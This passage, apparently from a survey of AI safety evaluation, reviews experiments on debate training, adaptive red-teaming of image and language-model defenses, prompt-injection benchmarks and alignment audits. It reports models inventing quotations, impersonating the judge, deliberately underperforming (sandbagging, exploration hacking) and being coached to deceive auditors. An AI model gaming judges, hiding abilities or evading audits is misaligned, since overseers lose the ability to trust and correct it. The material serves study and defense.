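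In a separate test, the researchers trained Bob, the critic, on true answers, and he learned to tell Alice's correct solutions from her wrong ones, so his mathematical ability was not the main obstacle. When they instead rewarded him for persuading the judge of the true verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

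A team in the MATS research program found similar behavior in 2026 with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, and a weaker judge. The model's answers to mathematics problems became more accurate during training, but the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones because the critic had learned to condemn everything. In a longer version of the protocol, where the critic spoke twice, it learned to say in its first turn that the solution looked right, then attack it in its last turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge did not penalize the critic for reversing its position.

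Kenton and colleagues point out that this model could already solve most of the problems, which came from an easier set. They think this led the MATS team to limit the length of the model's reasoning. The limit left room for improvement, but part of that improvement may have come from the model learning to work within the limit.

It may seem odd that answers improved while verdicts got worse. The research group Arcadia Alignment explains that a judge only has to be informative on average for training to work. Many training methods compare a model's answers with one another, so what matters is how much more often the judge accepts a correct answer than a wrong one. Suppose 90% of the answers are correct:

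| The judge accepts | Verdicts that are right | Advantage of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of correct answers, 85% of wrong ones | 87% | 10 points |
| 30% of correct answers, 5% of wrong ones | 37% | 25 points |

The second judge is wrong most of the time but gives Alice a stronger incentive to answer correctly. A developer could train with such a judge but could not use its verdict to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

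Rewarding the critic for false accusations may also have side effects, because the same model plays Alice. David Africa, a former competitive debater, warns in a reply to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) that training a model to debate aggressively might encourage bad behavior elsewhere, which none of these experiments measured.

### The advantage of speaking last

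Bob, the critic, has two advantages under protocol AB. He reads Alice's solution before choosing his attack, so he can adapt to it, while she must commit to a solution that will survive whatever he says. He also speaks last, so nobody can correct a false critique.

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends two rules from American policy debate. The last speeches may not introduce new arguments, and the side that defends the proposal speaks both first and last. Under the first rule, the MATS critic could not have saved its attack for the end. But the judge would have to tell a new argument from a reply to an old one, and a weak judge might not be able to.

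Ethan Elasky, whose own experiments used untrained debaters, replied with other options. A debater could give up some reward for another round, as in Barnes and Christiano's recursion payments, so Alice could answer a false attack made in the last turn. The debaters could also write at the same time, without seeing each other's current message, though Elasky points out that both could still save their best arguments for the last turn. Africa objects that special roles and rules make a protocol harder to analyze and may weaken the benefit of training a model against itself.

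Protocol ABA tests one of these ideas by giving Alice the last word. Kenton and colleagues found no advantage for ABA over AB with the normal judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The quality of the weakened judge's verdicts held up best under ABA, less well under AB and worst under A. Training with the weakened judge under ABA produced almost the same accuracy as training with the normal judge under AB.

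The debates themselves were less encouraging. With the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Alice answered with accusations of her own, using bold type and capital letters. Giving her the last word helped the judge, but it also rewarded her for matching Bob's tactics.

### Does the critic need to train?

Arcadia Alignment studied this question in 2026 without changing any model's weights. It used *best-of-N selection*, which means sampling several answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. The judge was usually a version of Qwen3.6, which answered yes or no.

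If the samples are ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the probability that best-of-n selection picks the one with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the judge's favorite is chosen 18% of the time and the one ranked 25th about 0.03% of the time. The researchers could select critiques the same way, keeping those that most reduced the judge's confidence in a solution. This let them strengthen the two sides separately.

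Selecting solutions with no critic lowered accuracy on programming problems but raised it by 20 percentage points on visual puzzles. Adding a critic improved accuracy overall. Selecting stronger critiques made essentially no further difference. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, who conclude that training Bob alongside Alice is "essential." Their evidence is a brief report, without figures, of preliminary runs in which debates with an untrained critic did about as well as protocol A or worse. Arcadia's evidence is also limited, because there were few questions and the estimates became noisier as selection became stronger. The researchers say their results don't settle whether strengthening the critic helps.

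Both findings could be right, because training can produce behavior that selection cannot. If a trick appears in 1 of every 10,000 answers, choosing the best of 20 can raise its frequency to at most 1 in 500. Training raised the frequency of Alice's impersonation of the judge to nearly 100%. A fixed critic may be good enough for the solutions a model already writes but fail once the model has learned to write very different ones. Arcadia's researchers found that selecting the best of ten solutions was enough to cause some judge hacking, but they acknowledge that their method cannot reveal tricks that a model learns on one question and applies to others.

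Their unselected critic was also unusually reliable. They scored each solution by averaging the judge's confidence over many critiques, whereas Kenton and colleagues' Alice normally faced one critique per solution. In a follow-up, an Arcadia researcher found that averaging had a large effect and choosing the harshest critiques usually had very little. Averaging over several untrained critics might therefore be an alternative to training one, though it would take more computing.

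In one of Arcadia's examples, a program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. For a network with a central starting point and two ends, each one step away, the program's answer was 6. The correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. After a critique that found no failing case, the judge was 59% confident that the program was correct. A stronger critique used this case and reduced the judge's confidence to zero, but it wrongly gave the correct answer as 4. The judge therefore reached the right verdict because of a false calculation, and this would count as a success for debate if only verdicts were measured.

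A more direct test would be to freeze Bob partway through training and keep training Alice. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the steps and Alice after about 40%. If Alice's accuracy did not fall against the frozen Bob, the critic would need some training but would not have to keep adapting.

### Models that avoid the right behavior

Training can only reinforce what a model tries. *Exploration hacking* is when a model deliberately avoids some behavior so that training won't reinforce it. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of this by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but training brought it back to about the usual peak, with or without Bob. By the end, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems normally. Bob did not always recover. When the researchers told him to mislead the weakened judge,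 he kept inventing errors throughout training.

A narrower instruction to answer badly was harder to train away. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-30B to answer all multiple-choice questions wrongly, then used debate to train it to answer correctly. During the debates, they told the model to keep answering badly on health questions, which made up about 14% of the training set. Accuracy recovered well on other topics but much more slowly on health, and longer debates slowed that recovery further.

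The judges tended to penalize the debaters for trying to answer badly, so they were not being fooled. But learning on other topics no longer carried over to health, a failure the researchers call *generalization splitting*. Training only on other topics restored accuracy on health almost completely for debaters without the instruction, but barely helped those with it. When half the training questions were about health, both groups recovered at the same rate. Kenton and colleagues' Alice, by contrast, had been told to fail on every problem, so training on any problem helped to correct her.

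In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues studied weak judges. They trained a critic to accept false claims about health, then tried to reverse this. The judge caught the critic accepting a false claim with probability c, so the critic's average reward for accepting one was 1 − c, while its reward for objecting was always 1. Objecting was therefore the best strategy for any c above zero. But a protocol that rewards the right behavior can still take too long to teach it, and the critic recovered more slowly as c fell. With a perfect judge, it went from catching 8% of the false claims to about 74% after 6,380 steps and was still improving, while a critic without the initial bad training had reached about 90% much earlier.

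### A failed attempt to train prover-estimator debate

All the experiments above used simple debates in which the critic attacks a whole solution. Guan and Hou tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, where Alice splits her claim into subclaims and Bob gives each one a probability. They used questions about long stories and started with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters.

Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and his probabilities did not reliably improve. Alice's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far she had moved from her starting point stayed almost flat, so she had learned very little. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days to train for 120 rounds.

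The experiment departed from the theorem in several ways:

| What the theorem assumes | What happened in the experiment |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob compete, and one gains what the other loses | Bob trained separately to match another model's labels |
| Alice can answer every subclaim correctly | Many subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support |
| Small errors about subclaims can't change the conclusion much | Nobody measured this |
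| Bob's replies are close to the best possible | Bob's probabilities were often near 50% |
| The final judgment is correct | Other language models judged the final claims, and the rewards were noisy |

To meet the stability requirement, Guan and Hou checked each final claim several times and took a majority vote. The vote makes the final judgment more reliable but doesn't change how the subclaims combine, which is what the requirement is about.

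They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, rather than to scale. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Alice was updated only once every five rounds, or at most 20 times in 100 rounds. The debates were also short, and none of the tests included a deliberately hidden flaw. As the researchers say, the result does not refute the theorem. Small models trained this way did not learn to play the game, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether lying would help more capable models win.

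### What a safety case would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI research agent won't sabotage its work. The agent would run in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours and return something like a research paper. The developer would then reset the data center. The four key claims are that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that playing well means being correct most of the time, that the agent won't become much less accurate in use, and that occasional errors can't cause a disaster.

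The first claim needs evidence that neither debater is holding back strategies that would earn a high reward. Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence. They tested each player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other and saw no sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies. But two players can also settle into play that is far from the best. Guan and Hou's result shows that players do not automatically reach good play, and Brown and colleagues show that even a poorly executed attempt to hold back can slow training on a particular topic.

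The sketch suggests checking for this by keeping Alice fixed and continuing to train Bob. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't avoiding better play. A large fall would be harder to interpret, because a Bob with no word limit could beat an honest Alice by writing longer critiques.

The second claim depends on the judge. According to the sketch, the judge's random mistakes should average out during training, but systematic ones will not. Kenton and colleagues and the MATS team both tested mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong, and both found systematic mistakes that a critic could exploit. Word limits contained the problem in one of the two cases. The sketch assumes that developers will use debate for questions about AI research, where they would have no answer key for checking whether a limit was working.

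The same claim also requires that obfuscated arguments don't win and that small errors don't overturn conclusions. None of these training experiments tested either assumption. The sketch also raises the concern that a prover might define a term differently in different subclaims. Cross-examination would address this, but prover-estimator debate does not, and none of these experiments trained a model with cross-examination.

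To support the third claim, the developer would keep training the agent while it is in use. This helps only if the reward still favors true answers. Under protocol A, more training eventually made answers worse, so continued training could cause the drift it is meant to prevent. Under debate, accuracy held steady throughout Kenton and colleagues' runs, but those runs drew all their problems from one source, and an agent in use would meet new kinds of questions.

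The fourth claim is mostly about the data center and what leaves it. The sketch proposes several debates about the final paper, which the developer would use only if it passed all of them. If each debate wrongly approved a bad paper 5% of the time, independently, a bad paper would pass all of three debates about once in 8,000 attempts. But if the agent has learned a trick that fools the judge, the trick will probably work in all three.

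The models in these training experiments were well behind the leading systems of December 2026. A stronger judge might ignore capital letters and invented quotations, but a stronger debater might find errors in judgment that are harder for researchers to notice. The sketch concludes that developers could not make a strong case with the techniques available in 2025. The later experiments are better evidence that a critic can slow judge hacking, but developers still cannot tell when the critic has stopped working on questions without known answers.

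## Testing with attackers who adapt: red teams and audits

A developer who can't tell whether a check still works can have a red team attack it and count the successful attacks. That count means little unless the developer also reports what the attackers knew, how many attempts they had, what they learned from each attempt, and how the check treated honest users. Researchers learned this from years of misleading tests on image classifiers.

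### Image defenses that failed once attackers adapted

Changes too small for people to notice can make an image classifier give a picture the wrong label. Researchers call the altered pictures *adversarial examples*. Some defenses try to label them correctly, and others try to detect and reject them.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. One detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker didn't know it was there, but an attacker who knew about it succeeded every time and had to alter the pictures only about 10% more.

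A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading conference, leaving out two that came with mathematical proofs. Its attacks completely defeated six and partly defeated a seventh. One research team had reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack it tried and had dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found a feasible way to attack that defense, and its accuracy fell to zero. They couldn't disprove the claims for the remaining two defenses, but those kept only 47% and 15% accuracy under attack.

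Almost no defense papers included adaptive tests in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still defeated all thirteen defenses they examined. Many of the defenders had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen for variety, so their result is not a failure rate for all published defenses. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that a newer defense also had very little robustness and had been poorly tested.

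The pattern has repeated with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past twelve recent defenses, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

### Rules for a meaningful test

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues drew rules from these failures. A defender should first state a *threat model*, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one nobody can say what result would prove the defender wrong. For a team that uses an AI reviewer to check code, the attacker's goal might be to get a faulty change approved. The attacker might know the reviewer's instructions and be able to write the change's description and answer objections, but not to alter the reviewer.

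The attacker should know how the defense works, since defenders can't count on keeping a design secret. Carlini and colleagues allow small secrets if the defender can easily replace them and the attacker can't discover them by using the system. Picking the files to review at random after each submission meets both conditions. A fixed list fails the second, because a coder who submits enough changes will learn which files the reviewer reads.

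Random testing can't replace an attacker who knows where to look, because it is likely to miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Athalye and colleagues also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing time. Making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the defense more robust. Their argument assumes that the attacker has a copy of the system to practice on. When attackers must go through a company's service, the company can limit their attempts, and a test may include that limit if the company enforces it.

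When several attacks are available, the defender should count a case as lost if any of them succeeds. If one attack works on 40% of cases and another works on a different 40%, reporting either alone gives a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds 80% of the time. A defender who changes the system after a test needs to run a new adaptive test on the changed version.

A red team may also fail because it is weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes planting known failures in a defense and checking whether the attack finds them. A code-review team could give its AI reviewer a hidden weakness, such as approving every change that mentions a certain word. If the red team never finds this weakness, its failure to beat the normal reviewer is little evidence that the normal reviewer is secure.

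Checklists are less reliable. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a bad test, such as an attack that fails even when the attacker can change the picture without limit. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers then began to treat them as a conclusive test, although some faulty defenses show none of the signs.

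### How much attempts and feedback matter

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML 2026 conference, measured the effect of repeated attack attempts on AI agents. In each of 21 scenarios, the defender has a job, such as reviewing code or assessing a vendor, and the attacker controls part of what the defender reads. A program checks whether the defender did something forbidden, such as approving vulnerable code.

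The attacker is also a language model. It has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier responses, while the defender starts afresh each time. Three models played both roles in 945 battles. The table shows the share of battles the attacker had won after a given number of rounds.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
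| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A test that stopped after the first round would have made all three defenders look almost invulnerable, but the attackers' success rate was still rising at round 15. Jain and colleagues report slightly higher rates for 15 rounds in their conference abstract, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

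To test whether extra rounds help attackers only by giving them more attempts, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers 15 attempts but no memory of the earlier ones. These attackers won none of 36 battles, while attackers with memory won 13 of 36. In these scenarios, the attackers needed feedback to succeed.

Feedback doesn't always help. In early experiments for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacker with ten adaptive turns did worse than one that repeated its first turn ten times independently. If a single attempt works with probability p, the chance that at least one of T independent attempts works is

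1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

With p = 20%, roughly the average for a single turn in that work, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 89% of the time, so adaptation can add little. In Jain and colleagues' scenarios, first attempts almost never worked, so an attacker had much more to gain from adapting.

*MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one multi-turn attack may beat another only because it has a larger search budget. In *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that authorize payments, the advantage of multi-turn attacks came almost entirely from one family of attacks. A red team should therefore report how often it succeeds with the same number of attempts and no feedback.

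Remembering earlier rounds also helps the defender. In another test, attackers won 31 of 54 battles against defenders that started afresh each round, but only 17 of 54 against defenders that remembered. A code reviewer who can see a coder's rejected submissions may have a similar advantage.

Attacks collected for a static test may not carry over to another model. Jain and colleagues saved the messages from 62 successful battles and replayed them. The messages worked again in 67% of trials on the same model, but in only 12% on the other models. A model can therefore look safe in a static test just because someone collected the attacks against a different model.

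An overall success rate also hides particular weaknesses. Opus and GPT-5.4 had similar totals, but in a follow-up Opus revealed a protected password in 30 of 60 battles and GPT-5.4 in 6 of 60. Adding a paragraph of instructions to the defenders' prompt reduced attackers' wins from 13 of 45 to zero in one scenario, but in the password scenario attackers won 18 of 45 battles both with and without the added paragraph. The main experiment had only five battles for each scenario and pair of models, so an attacker that won none of the five could still have a true success rate as high as 43%.

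The results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. When Jain and colleagues searched the defenders' output more broadly for forbidden content, the number of successes rose from 108 to 152. *APort Vault* avoids some of this uncertainty by checking which payment actions the agent carried out. One AI judge in that work missed 35.6% of the confirmed successes, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the agent much safer than it was.

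### Counting the cost to honest users

A reviewer that rejects everything would pass all these security tests. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, therefore measure security and usability together. Their security score is the share of attackers who never succeed during a session, however many attempts they make. Their usability score is the share of honest users' sessions in which the defense blocks nothing. The two scores play roughly the roles of soundness and completeness. The developer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and looks for the defense with the highest value of

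(1 − λ) × security + λ × usability.

Suppose defense A stops 95% of attackers and leaves 80% of honest sessions undisturbed, while defense B stops 85% and leaves 97% undisturbed. B scores higher (0.91 against 0.875) when the two rates are weighted equally (λ = 0.5), but A scores higher (0.92 against 0.874) when honest sessions get a weight of only 0.2 (λ = 0.2). The better choice depends on how much harm a successful attack would cause.

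Pfister and colleagues collected attacks through a public game in which players tried to make a language model reveal a password. Over about five weeks in 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts to randomly varied combinations of models and defenses. Players saw a response to every prompt and could keep trying until they won or gave up. Because a player needed the password to advance, the game recorded successes without a judge.

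The hardest level combined three defenses. Everyone who reached it had already beaten each of the three separately, but only 2.9–6.4% of them, depending on the model's task, beat the combination. The researchers estimated that ending a session after three blocked prompts would have stopped 75% of the attacks that slipped past all the defenses, but would also have cut off some honest users.

Defenses can affect honest users even without blocking their requests. Instructing the model to protect the password made its answers to ordinary requests shorter and changed their content. The measured effect also depended heavily on which honest users the researchers considered. Most defenses scored very differently on 1,000 everyday requests than on 60 legitimate requests the researchers wrote to look suspicious.

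Better security doesn't have to make a system less useful. Jain and colleagues held a competition in which teams built defenses around the same model. One team's defense lost 8.5% of its battles, compared with 29.6% for the organizers' baseline. Both gave helpful answers to about 97% of ordinary requests on the first attempt. However, the ordinary requests came from different scenarios, and the team may have used different versions of its defense in the two tests.

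### Searching for a hidden objective

In an *auditing game*, a red team gives a model a hidden objective or flaw, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue high scores by illegitimate means and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams discovered the objective.

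*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which auditors look for models that hide their abilities during tests, which is called sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of the models did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team of the same size had to say which models were sandbagging. The game included models that did not sandbag because auditors who suspect every model would do well if all of them were sandbagging.

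| Stage | Time | What the auditors could do | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 160 person-hours | Read transcripts, vary the prompts, examine the models' internal activity | 1 of 5 |
| Second | 80 person-hours | Train the models on up to 16 correct examples | 2 of 5 |

In the first stage, the auditors accused all three innocent models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. They classified only one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. In the second stage, training on a single correct example restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But this sometimes improved innocent models too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a general detection rate.

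What auditors know in advance can matter more than how they ask. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favor a particular politician, but only in certain conversations. They then questioned the models in five ways, giving the auditor different amounts of information:

- An auditor who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty never detected it.
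- An auditor who also knew which conversations triggered the behavior still never detected it.
- An auditor who knew the politician's name, but not the trigger, detected the loyalty in at most 17% of attempts with any one method.

A language model that read samples of the training data could pick out the planted examples, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data. An auditor with access to that data may therefore have a better chance than one who can only ask more questions.

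In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), a researcher carried out honest and sabotaged versions of AI safety projects. Auditors then examined the record of one finished project at a time, without knowing whether it was honest, and had similar trouble catching the sabotage.

### Adaptation before an audit and during it

In all these games, the red team finished its work before the audit began. Taylor and colleagues used the same five models in both stages, and a completed research record can't change. A language model can adjust its answers within a conversation, but the auditor can always start again with a copy that remembers nothing, as in cross-examination. The auditors still did badly, even though only they could learn from one conversation to the next.

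Sheshadri and colleagues measured how much advance preparation helps a model conceal a behavior. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or inventing citations. An automated questioner drew out confessions, and the researchers then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was correct.

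The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its audits using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. But the results depended strongly on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time against the easiest group, which had learned its behavior from written descriptions and then received the weaker training against confession. It succeeded only 22.2% of the time against models that had learned from examples of the behavior and then received the stronger training. Against this second group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

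Attackers do more damage when they prepare for a particular audit method. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) told an AI red team how an audit worked and gave it 100 trials to write instructions that would help a model deceive the auditor. The auditor's success rate fell in all six combinations of model and method, including those where the auditor examined the model's internal activity. In five of the six, the auditor remained as confident as before, so its confidence did not reveal the additional errors.

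Daniels and colleagues then let an automated auditor revise its approach. The auditor could uncover the secrets of the original models but not those of the models with deceptive instructions. The red team had adapted to the audit method, but the deceptive instructions stayed fixed during the final test. That test used new questions, so the model did not adapt to the auditor's latest move.

These tests were harder than a real audit in one way, because a model would not normally get 100 practice trials with feedback. They also scored answers to individual questions, whereas an auditor who combined many questions and several methods might notice contradictions. But a developer who audits a model, retrains it and audits it again gives it some of that practice. Retraining until the audit finds nothing may produce a model that is better at passing the audit.

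Daniels and colleagues suggest training a model to evade some audit methods and then testing it with others. If it evaded those too, it would probably have learned a general way to deceive auditors. A developer could also save one method for the final version and avoid reusing it, as with a hidden test.
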